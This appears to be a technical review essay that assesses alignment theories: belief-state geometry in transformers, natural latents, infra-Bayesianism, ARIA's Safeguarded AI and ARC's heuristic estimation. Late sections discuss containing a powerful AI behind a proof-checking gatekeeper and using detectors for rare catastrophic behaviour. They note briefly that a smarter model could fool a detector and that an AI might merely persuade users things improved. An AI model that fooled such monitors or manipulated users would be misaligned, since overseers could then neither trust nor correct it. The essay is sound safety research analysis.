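The theory does best on the prediction test. Wang and Murfet used it to choose training data, and both of their bracket experiments changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, even though one prediction about $\lambda$ was wrong. They acknowledge that patterning is closely related to influence functions, although those usually target a model's predictions instead of its internal structure. A good next experiment would compare the two methods, with equal tuning, on a behaviour for which nobody can guess the right training examples.

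## Theories of beliefs, concepts and agents

Unlike singular learning theory, which starts from a network's parameters, computational mechanics starts from the data and describes what anyone must keep track of to predict it. The physicist James Crutchfield and others developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and a research group called Simplex now applies it to neural networks.

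### Belief states

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states, zero, one and random, each named after what the machine prints next. An observer who knows how the machine works but arrives partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. Then a 1 appears. The machine was either in state one, which always prints 1, or in state random, which prints 1 half of the time, so state one is twice as likely. The machine has since moved to its next state, so the observer now gives 2/3 to random and 1/3 to zero.

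This probability distribution over the hidden states is the observer's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities of printing $x$ while moving from one state to another, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the bottom line rescales the numbers so that they add up to one.

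Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next digit but different probabilities for later ones. If the first two digits are 01, the next is random and the one after it is certain to be 0. If they are 10, the machine is equally likely to be in state zero or state one, so the next digit is again 50–50, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. According to the theory, a network trained only to predict the next digit should still keep track of this difference, because it matters one step later. A theorem establishes this for ideal networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. It is only a hypothesis for transformers, because they can look back at the whole sequence.

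Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer represents belief states, using a process called Mess3 that has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state here is a probability distribution over the three hidden states, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token moves the point in its own way, and applying the three moves in every possible order produces a fractal. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences, then used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional final activations that best matched the belief states. The fractal appeared in that plane, including for data that the regression had not used, and it emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed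 to a point.

The picture is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear formula converts Mess3's belief states into next-token probabilities and back. So a network that linearly encoded only those probabilities would show the same fractal.

Another process in the 2024 paper was the better test. It generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. Finding this required combining the activations of all the layers. Rick Goldstein has built by hand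 a transformer that solves the same task without encoding belief states linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear encoding that training produced.

Later work made the predictions more detailed. Attention handles all positions in parallel, so it can't apply the update rule one token at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, changed the equations to allow for this, and could then predict the attention pattern as well as the geometry. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes at once and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so that nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Each process needs two dimensions, so a network that tracked them separately would use 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while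 one that tracked every combination would use $3^5 - 1 = 242$. The trained network ended up using about 10. Its activations had only 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but a network with 480 gave similar results.

### From toy processes to language models

Balcells and colleagues then studied six openly available language models. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly invented. The models had to work out the rules from the sequence alone. Late in the sequence, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different belief state, the model's predictions shifted to match it.

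In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They compared 12 models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden processes, then intervened on one model's activations. Interventions based on the internal quantities of a predictor that weighs only the last few tokens steered the model more reliably than those based on any other algorithm they tried. They conclude that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference". In another model, which predicted poorly, a probe read the belief state well, but replacing the whole activation with one from a different sequence failed to steer the output.

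These accounts are hard to tell apart because a belief state computed from only the last few tokens is often nearly correct. In the digit machine, any three digits in a row reveal the state, so a predictor that remembers only three digits would have the correct belief state once it had seen three. In Balcells and colleagues' four main examples, one model predicted about as well as a predictor that remembers 4 to 11 tokens. A cleaner test would use a process in which a single early token matters for a very long time.

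Probes can also succeed too easily. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that a linear probe could recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 random features. They recommend also running the regression backwards, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the hidden variables explain. In a wider network, that fraction was 0.99 after training with strong weight decay and about 0.2 for random features. Their tests on real models used images, but the caution applies here too, since Balcells and colleagues got surprisingly high probe scores even from sequences with no memory. The count of ten dimensions is stronger evidence, because it describes where most of the network's variation lies.

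Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so to move beyond letter sequences, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known one to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while its activations were pushed along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, and only to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on these documents learned to track the direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and only about 0.08 from having learned the ring. More convincingly, of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight directions, the true one best fitted how the first network arranged them in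 its activations. This was not so for the control.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief-like structure in ordinary web text, without planting any. The main test was whether a position inside a triangle or similar shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups of features passed in at least one of two versions of the test, and none of the three random control groups did. Only one of the five, which seems to concern grammatical person, also had a clear result from steering the model that supported the same interpretation. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

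Safety researchers would want to read the beliefs of models that developers have trained to act, but this training can change how a model uses its beliefs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, further trained small transformers on a task that depended on only one part of the belief state. After supervised training, the part of the information the task ignored that matters for predicting the next token was 98% as readable as before, but the influence of the ignored information had fallen to 15% of its earlier level. A probe could thus find a belief that the model no longer acts on. The influence survived under reinforcement learning that penalised moving away from the original model.

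Computational mechanics does best on the prediction test, since researchers calculated the fractal and the ten dimensions from the theory before finding them. It does less well on the restatement test because its update rule is Bayes' rule for a hidden Markov model, a standard tool in statistics, and a team with only that tool could have run the same probes. But the theory gave people a reason to look for information that the next prediction doesn't need. Results on the work test are mixed, because belief states explain the activations better than next-token probabilities do, but not clearly better than a short memory does. The modified equations do well on the approximation test, though so far only in small networks.

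The theory barely restricts which data can fit it, because any sequence of tokens matches some hidden process if the process can have enough states. This generality also makes the theory hard to scale, because the belief state for English would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, and nobody can calculate it. Models must be compressing it, possibly by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the process. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends that idea to agents that influence each other, again only in small transformers trained on artificial data.

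It would count against the theory if a network predicted a process almost perfectly but no layer, or combination of layers, distinguished belief states that share a next-token prediction. It would be just as damaging to the theory's usefulness for alignment if interventions on belief states in natural text never worked better than interventions based on the last few words.

### Natural latents

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden states. Someone who wants an AI to protect people's health has no list of hidden states to start from, and first needs to know whether the AI has any concept that matches "health". In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concepts translate into another's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't directly observed.

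Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time. Someone flips one of these coins 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The kind of coin satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the kind of coin, the first batch of flips carries no further information about the second.
- **Redundancy:** either batch alone reveals the kind of coin, with a negligible chance of error.

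A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the flips. Alice's variable is the kind of coin. Bob may use any other variable that mediates between the batches, however detailed. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's. If it didn't, someone who knew Bob's variable would sometimes still be unsure of the kind of coin. Each batch would still reveal the kind, so the batches would carry information about each other, and Bob's variable would not mediate between them.

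Natural latents are also the only mediating variables with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his variable, because someone who knows that batch can learn nothing more from it about the second. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must be a function of the first batch alone and, by the same argument, of the second alone, which is the redundancy condition.

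Real cases satisfy the conditions only roughly. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates exactly, but no number of flips pins it down exactly. The majority result of a batch is close to redundant, since seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the other. But the majority result doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 90% heads suggests about 90% in the second, not merely more than half. A more general theorem still connects the two variables. If $\Lambda$ mediates with error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\Lambda'$ is redundant with error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$ is

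$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could mean that a yes-or-no concept translates wrongly 1.6% of the time in every kind of situation, or that the translation is a pure guess in 12% of situations and certain in the rest. The coin example is closer to the second case, because most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias near a half. The difference matters for safety because a translation with a small average error can still fail completely in unusual cases.

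A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, whereas an AI worth worrying about may predict much better than people do. Natural latents also don't always exist. When they do, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it inside a network. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

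Their paper contains no experiment on a trained network. It cites earlier evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which the theory might explain but did not predict. Someone could test the theory by training several networks on data with a known natural latent and other variables that are just as useful for prediction but satisfy only one of the conditions for a natural latent. If the networks shared the other variables as reliably as the natural latent, the theory would explain little about why minds converge on the same concepts. And if concepts such as harm or consent did not satisfy the conditions even roughly, the theory would be of little use for alignment.

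Natural latents do better on the approximation test than most formalisms in this field because their theorems include error terms. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, but grouping them helps, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. Natural latents also do well on the restatement test, because the theorem adds an exact condition and a bound to the familiar idea that good concepts show up in many places. Temperature passes the fit test, since separate parts of a gas at equilibrium all reveal it and have almost nothing else in common. It is less certain that moral concepts pass. The coin with an unknown bias works as a small ablation, because dropping either condition loses the guarantee. The work, scale and prediction tests for real networks need experiments.

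Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same question through how information is stored. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when everything has to be encoded. If a city's records were compressed into one short file, a clerk would have to unpack the whole file to look up a single address. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question needs only a few of them, a property that *condensation and relevance* calls "local relevance". These pieces are the candidate concepts. The theory could help where no variable is both mediating and redundant, but its advocates would have to show that networks sort information in this way.

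### Infra-Bayesianism

Alice and Bob agree about what they will see, and the observer of the digit machine knows exactly how it works. But a real agent has no complete model of its surroundings, which include people, machines and the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such agents.

A Bayesian agent's guarantees usually assume that one of its hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent can become very confident in a false one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave part of the world undescribed. For example, the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and the others could be anything" stands for the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. It can be true even if the other digits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model.

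The agent judges each policy by its worst case over the set. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Nobody knows how these probabilities are determined, and they may change every round. The agent chooses the second machine because it guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4.

A known flaw of worst-case reasoning is that an agent may abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose the world is either A or B, and a fair coin will be tossed. On tails, the agent receives 1 in A and nothing in B. On heads, it can either take a sure 0.4 or bet on B, which gives 1 in B and nothing in A. Before the toss, planning to bet gives an average of 0.5 in both worlds, while planning to take the 0.4 gives an average of 0.7 in A but only 0.2 in B, so betting has the better worst case. Once the coin lands heads, an agent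 that ignores the tails branch compares the bet's worst case of 0 with the sure 0.4, and takes the 0.4 instead.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching an offset to each distribution. The offset is the value of the branches that observation has ruled out, here 0.5 for world A and 0 for world B. With the offsets included, the totals are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. The offsets are the main difference between infra-Bayesianism and older theories that also judge choices by the worst case over a set of distributions.

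The theory's guarantees are bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If total regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the fair comparison is with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, because no higher reward can be guaranteed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, includes models that guarantee something about only one recommended action in each situation. The guarantee can be as weak as a lower limit on the average sum of the reward and a score for the next situation.

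In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present an implementation that they call the first proof of concept, years after the first theoretical papers. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and stores only the extreme points of each set of distributions. When the set contained a single distribution, the implementation behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

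In their most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one giving a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
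|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. The arms differ by 0.4 per round, so it chose the worse arm about 99 times.

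A Bayesian agent with an intermediate prior would have been a more informative control. The figures imply that choosing the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid the trapped arm whenever it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. Most priors would have produced the same caution without any new mathematics. The slot-machine example has the same weakness. Aryal and colleagues compare their agent there with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case, and acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

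They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with $10 only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly throughout, but it knew the pay-offs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. An agent following evidential decision theory, an older rule that treats one's own choice as evidence about the prediction, would also take only the closed box in this case.

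Judged by these experiments, infra-Bayesianism fails the work test, since simple cautious agents would do about as well. It does better on restatement, because the plain version, "choose the best worst case", omits the offsets that stop an agent from abandoning its plans. The fit is good in principle, as every real agent is smaller than its world. But someone has to choose the set of possibilities. If the set is too wide, almost every action has a terrible worst case, and if it leaves out the truth, the guarantee no longer holds.

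The proof of concept hardly tests approximation or scale. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds grow linearly with time, so the average loss may not shrink. The prediction test barely applies because the theory describes how an agent should reason, not how trained networks do.

Infra-Bayesianism should have its clearest advantage on tasks where an agent learns over many steps, other agents react to its policy, and its models describe only part of what happens. If a well-tuned Bayesian agent with a cautious prior, or an existing robust reinforcement learning method, did as well on such tasks, there would be little reason to use infra-Bayesianism in practice. There would also be little reason to use it if any set of possible worlds wide enough to contain a realistic one guaranteed the agent no better result than doing nothing.

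## Guarantees from categorical world models and heuristic arguments

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, set out in 2024 to prove that AI systems are safe within a mathematical description of their surroundings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to use a network's parameters to calculate how often the network will behave dangerously, before that behaviour appears in tests. Both aim to find dangers that ordinary testing could miss.

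### A box with a checker

The original plan for Safeguarded AI was to isolate a powerful AI and give it only well-defined problems, such as designing a controller for an electricity grid. A gatekeeper would release the controller only if it came with a valid proof of safety. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) compares this to keeping a powerful genie in a mathematical box. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had in mind a middle period when AI systems are too dangerous to release but people can still contain them.

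*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose an AI has designed a cooling controller for a machine. In the world model, the temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3, and otherwise falls by one degree. The specification requires that a machine starting 10 degrees below the danger level has less than a 0.1% chance of ever reaching it. No simulation runs long enough to confirm "ever", but a short certificate can. Let $d$ be the number of degrees below the danger level, and let $V = 2^{-d}$. One minute later, the average value of $V$ is

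$$\tfrac13\cdot 2^{-(d-1)} + \tfrac23\cdot 2^{-(d+1)} = 2^{-d},$$

so on average $V$ never rises. It starts at $2^{-10}$ and equals 1 at the danger level. If the chance of getting there were higher than $2^{-10}$, or 0.098%, the average would have to rise above its starting value. The controller therefore meets the specification.

The checker only has to verify one line of algebra. It doesn't matter who found $V$ or how, so the gatekeeper can accept proofs from an untrusted AI.

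The certificate also tolerates some errors in the world model, because the average of $V$ falls if the true chance of a rise is below 1/3. A cautious modeller can therefore use an estimate of that chance that is probably too high. But if the true chance is 0.4, the proof, though still correct, no longer describes the real machine, and the risk of reaching the danger level is 1.7%, about 18 times what the certificate allows.

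### What category theory was supposed to contribute

Describing a real system often requires several kinds of model. In a vaccine supply chain, an engineer might model the temperature of a refrigerator with a differential equation and the movement of batches between warehouses with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place. The engineer might model breakdowns with a Markov process, which gives the probabilities of moving from one condition to another. The chance that a spoiled batch reaches a clinic depends on all three.

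Category theory was supposed to provide a common language for such models, so that people could connect them and prove things about the combined model. The translations into this language would be functors, so they would preserve the connections between models.

Six of the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* have some form of the word "category" in their titles. The list also includes a project on computational mechanics and one led by Vanessa Kosoy, so ARIA did not rely on category theory alone. The teams were to jointly produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

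Checking components separately could save a lot of work. Ten components with ten possible conditions each have 10 billion combined conditions, but checking each component separately leaves only 100. Separate checks are not always enough, since two heaters that are each safe on a circuit may overload it together. A useful theory therefore has to specify what each part may assume about the others, and prove that the separate certificates then combine into one for the whole system. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead projects in the programme, wrote a paper in April 2026 on doing this for Lyapunov functions, a type of certificate often used to show that a system settles down.

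A theorem of that kind would pass the restatement test. The common language alone does less well on that test, because engineers already connect different kinds of model by agreeing on what the models exchange. In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci says that much of the toolkit combines existing methods and that the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once.

There is some evidence that ideas are moving between fields. Baez's mathematics for joining epidemic models, developed for work like StockFlow, helped to inspire Myers's theory of systems, which Baez expects to play a big role in the programme. So far this is a shared way of building models, and there would be stronger evidence of its value if someone used it to verify a system.

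The fit test again rules out little. A narrower version, which checks whether the parts interact in few enough ways for separate proofs to be easier than one large proof, is more useful. The plan does well on the approximation test because a suitably cautious world model keeps the guarantee valid. The prediction test hardly applies to a modelling language. For the work test, two teams could verify the same mixed system, one with the categorical language and the other with a conventional modelling language chosen for the task.

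### The change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million of the programme's £59 million for AI systems specialised in building the models and proofs, but it cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the skills the money was meant to develop. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

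Nora Ammann later took over as director. Her new programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into tooling, the part of the programme that includes the mathematics. Her second reason for the change is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes.

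Neither reason concerns the mathematics, so the change is hardly evidence for or against category theory. ARIA gave tooling more money because of what it expected from AI, not because the theory had produced results.

Ammann still bets on categorical foundations. Her most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. It represents data as tables and lets people state what they want to know without stating how to find it. Software can then use the theory's equations to find a faster method. Suppose a shop has a million orders, a thousand of them from today, and wants the customer addresses for today's orders. Matching every order to a customer and then discarding the old orders takes a million matches. Discarding the old orders first reduces that to a thousand, and an equation in the theory guarantees the same answer.

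Comparing categorical world models to Codd's equations sets a high but useful standard. Codd's equations save work on ordinary tasks, and most database users have never had to learn them. The equivalent for categorical world models would be a rule that lets software replace one huge proof with many small ones.

### A precedent without category theory

Ammann's main evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. The verified components, which included the microkernel seL4 (a microkernel is the small core of an operating system), held up under sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The developers of seL4 had proved it correct in 2009 with a general-purpose proof assistant, without needing category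 theory. However, the effort required for proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system.

HACMS is therefore a precedent for verification but not for categorical foundations, and is the baseline for judging them. Dalrymple suggested a first demonstration could be a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If ARIA's teams build one, the ease of writing proofs with AI may explain most of the success. To find out whether category theory contributed, someone would have to build the same firewall with HACMS's methods and equally good AI.

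Starting with cybersecurity probably makes the programme more likely to produce something useful soon, but it also makes the programme a poorer test of its mathematics, because older methods already work on software. The argument for a common modelling language is stronger for systems that combine software with physical processes, randomness and neural networks.

ARIA's money has already supported some software. The Topos Institute, whose British branch ARIA largely funds, demonstrated CatColab, a program for building models based on category theory, at a meeting of 50 category theorists and software engineers in Bristol in August 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes.

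These are modelling tools rather than verified systems. The call for teams to verify security-critical systems closed on 1 July 2026, so it is too early to judge that part by its results. The call also funds teams to attack verified systems, which is a good way to find false assumptions behind a proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Estimating behaviour from structure

ARC accepts heuristic arguments in place of proofs. A heuristic argument is a chain of plausible assumptions that leads to a numerical estimate, and people can revise it when they notice something it left out. A typical assumption is that two events are independent unless there is a known reason for a connection.

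The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector that raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds in one run out of a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is one in $10^{18}$. Estimating this chance from random runs would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

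But if the same rare input triggers all three, the chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC answers that such a connection must have a cause in the network's structure, and that an estimator given a description of that cause can account for the connection.

For a network, the calculation goes layer by layer. Suppose two inputs vary independently, each following a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each goes into its own neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average output of each neuron is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, and the variance is 0.341. A third neuron subtracts the second output from the first and again replaces negative results with zero. Before this last step, the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as a bell curve gives a final average of

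$$\sqrt{0.682}\times 0.399 \approx 0.329.$$

The exact answer is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference does not follow a bell curve. For instance, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons output zero. Running about 120 random inputs through this network would typically give an equally accurate estimate.

ARC reduces such errors by tracking more cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so the sum is approximately Gaussian and a few corrections remove much of the error.

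### Sampling as the baseline

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used to have no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. According to its *Research update*, one attempt to define good heuristic estimates by formal accuracy properties had problems even with small, simple sets of arguments, and the researchers rejected that definition. In 2025 they chose the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling.

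Their matching sampling principle is a conjecture about every network. It holds that some structural estimator $G$ takes no longer than running $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs through the network, up to a constant factor, and on average satisfies

$$(G-\mu)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the network's true average output and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its output. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from that many samples. The estimator may use a description of the network's structure, as long as the description is not much longer than the list of parameters.

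In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) showed how to do this for wide networks with random weights. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough allowed error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

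It did even better on rare events, which matter most for safety. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples need, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30%, whereas sampling is nearly useless for events that rare.

Using sampling as the baseline seems to have helped. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the basic algorithm dates from 2022, but that the researchers found the details that made it accurate only because they had started trying to beat sampling.

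The method still often takes longer than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC has made little effort to optimise the code. It also gets worse as networks get deeper, and it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the estimator would have to track the right ones. ARC hopes to follow a network through training and update the description of its structure at each step. Until that works, the method can't be used to analyse a model that people would want to use.

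### An open contest

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its estimates for random networks by any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says it strongly expects that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since a better algorithm may exist. But the advantage of one of ARC's own methods fell sharply with depth, from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries.

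In an update, the survey's compiler, jamesrahenry (2026), describes a promising entry that used no sampling. It had roughly half the error of a more elaborate ARC method and used about 1/200 of the arithmetic, but its error was still about eight times that of a sampler that spreads its inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random. Structural estimates worked better as aids to sampling. The same team reduced a sampler's squared error by 18% by correcting its result with an approximate calculation of the early layers.

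For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This is a sensible way to encourage research on those methods, but it makes the contest a narrower test of a principle that is supposed to cover every network. A win for structural methods would show that they can handle moderate depth, but the contest does not test them on trained networks.

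ARC also made a stronger conjecture, which turned out to be false, that a structural estimator can always strictly beat sampling by keeping the running total of its squared error finite. With sampling, the squared error after $N$ samples is proportional to $1/N$, so the running total grows without limit, like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a finite total is possible for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling.

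Heuristic arguments thus work well on wide, shallow, random networks. On the scale test, they improve with width but get worse with depth, and they work poorly on deep networks. On the restatement test, much as with µP, an engineer could run the algorithm from a list of formulas, but researchers used the theory to find those formulas. ARC deserves credit for choosing a baseline that can outperform its methods, which few advocates of the other formalisms have done.

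### When the specification is wrong

A proof or an estimate can be perfect even when the specification is wrong. In the cooling example, a controller could meet the specification by switching the machine off, even if a hospital depends on it. One form of specification that Ammann proposes limits the probability of harm compared with the system doing nothing. That would rule out switching the machine off only if someone had counted the hospital's loss as a harm.

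Ammann accepts much of this objection. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds tools for finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system can decide which risks are acceptable.

ARC has the same problem with its catastrophe detector. The figure of one in $10^{18}$ estimates the chance that the detector reports a catastrophe. If the detector misses a type of catastrophe that happens in one run out of a million, the real risk is at least one in a million, however accurate the estimate is. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

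In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to. The target he finds most plausible is an AI that helps users according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Training such an AI would require a way to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user that it has improved. Winer considers this a real technical problem and does not expect to be able to test solutions for years.

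The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. The operators of a water system can state fairly precisely which messages a firewall should let through, but nobody can be as precise about what a general-purpose assistant must never do. However, older verification methods are also most likely to be enough for firewalls. The new mathematics would add most in systems that are harder to model and test, and people often don't yet know how to write specifications for those systems.
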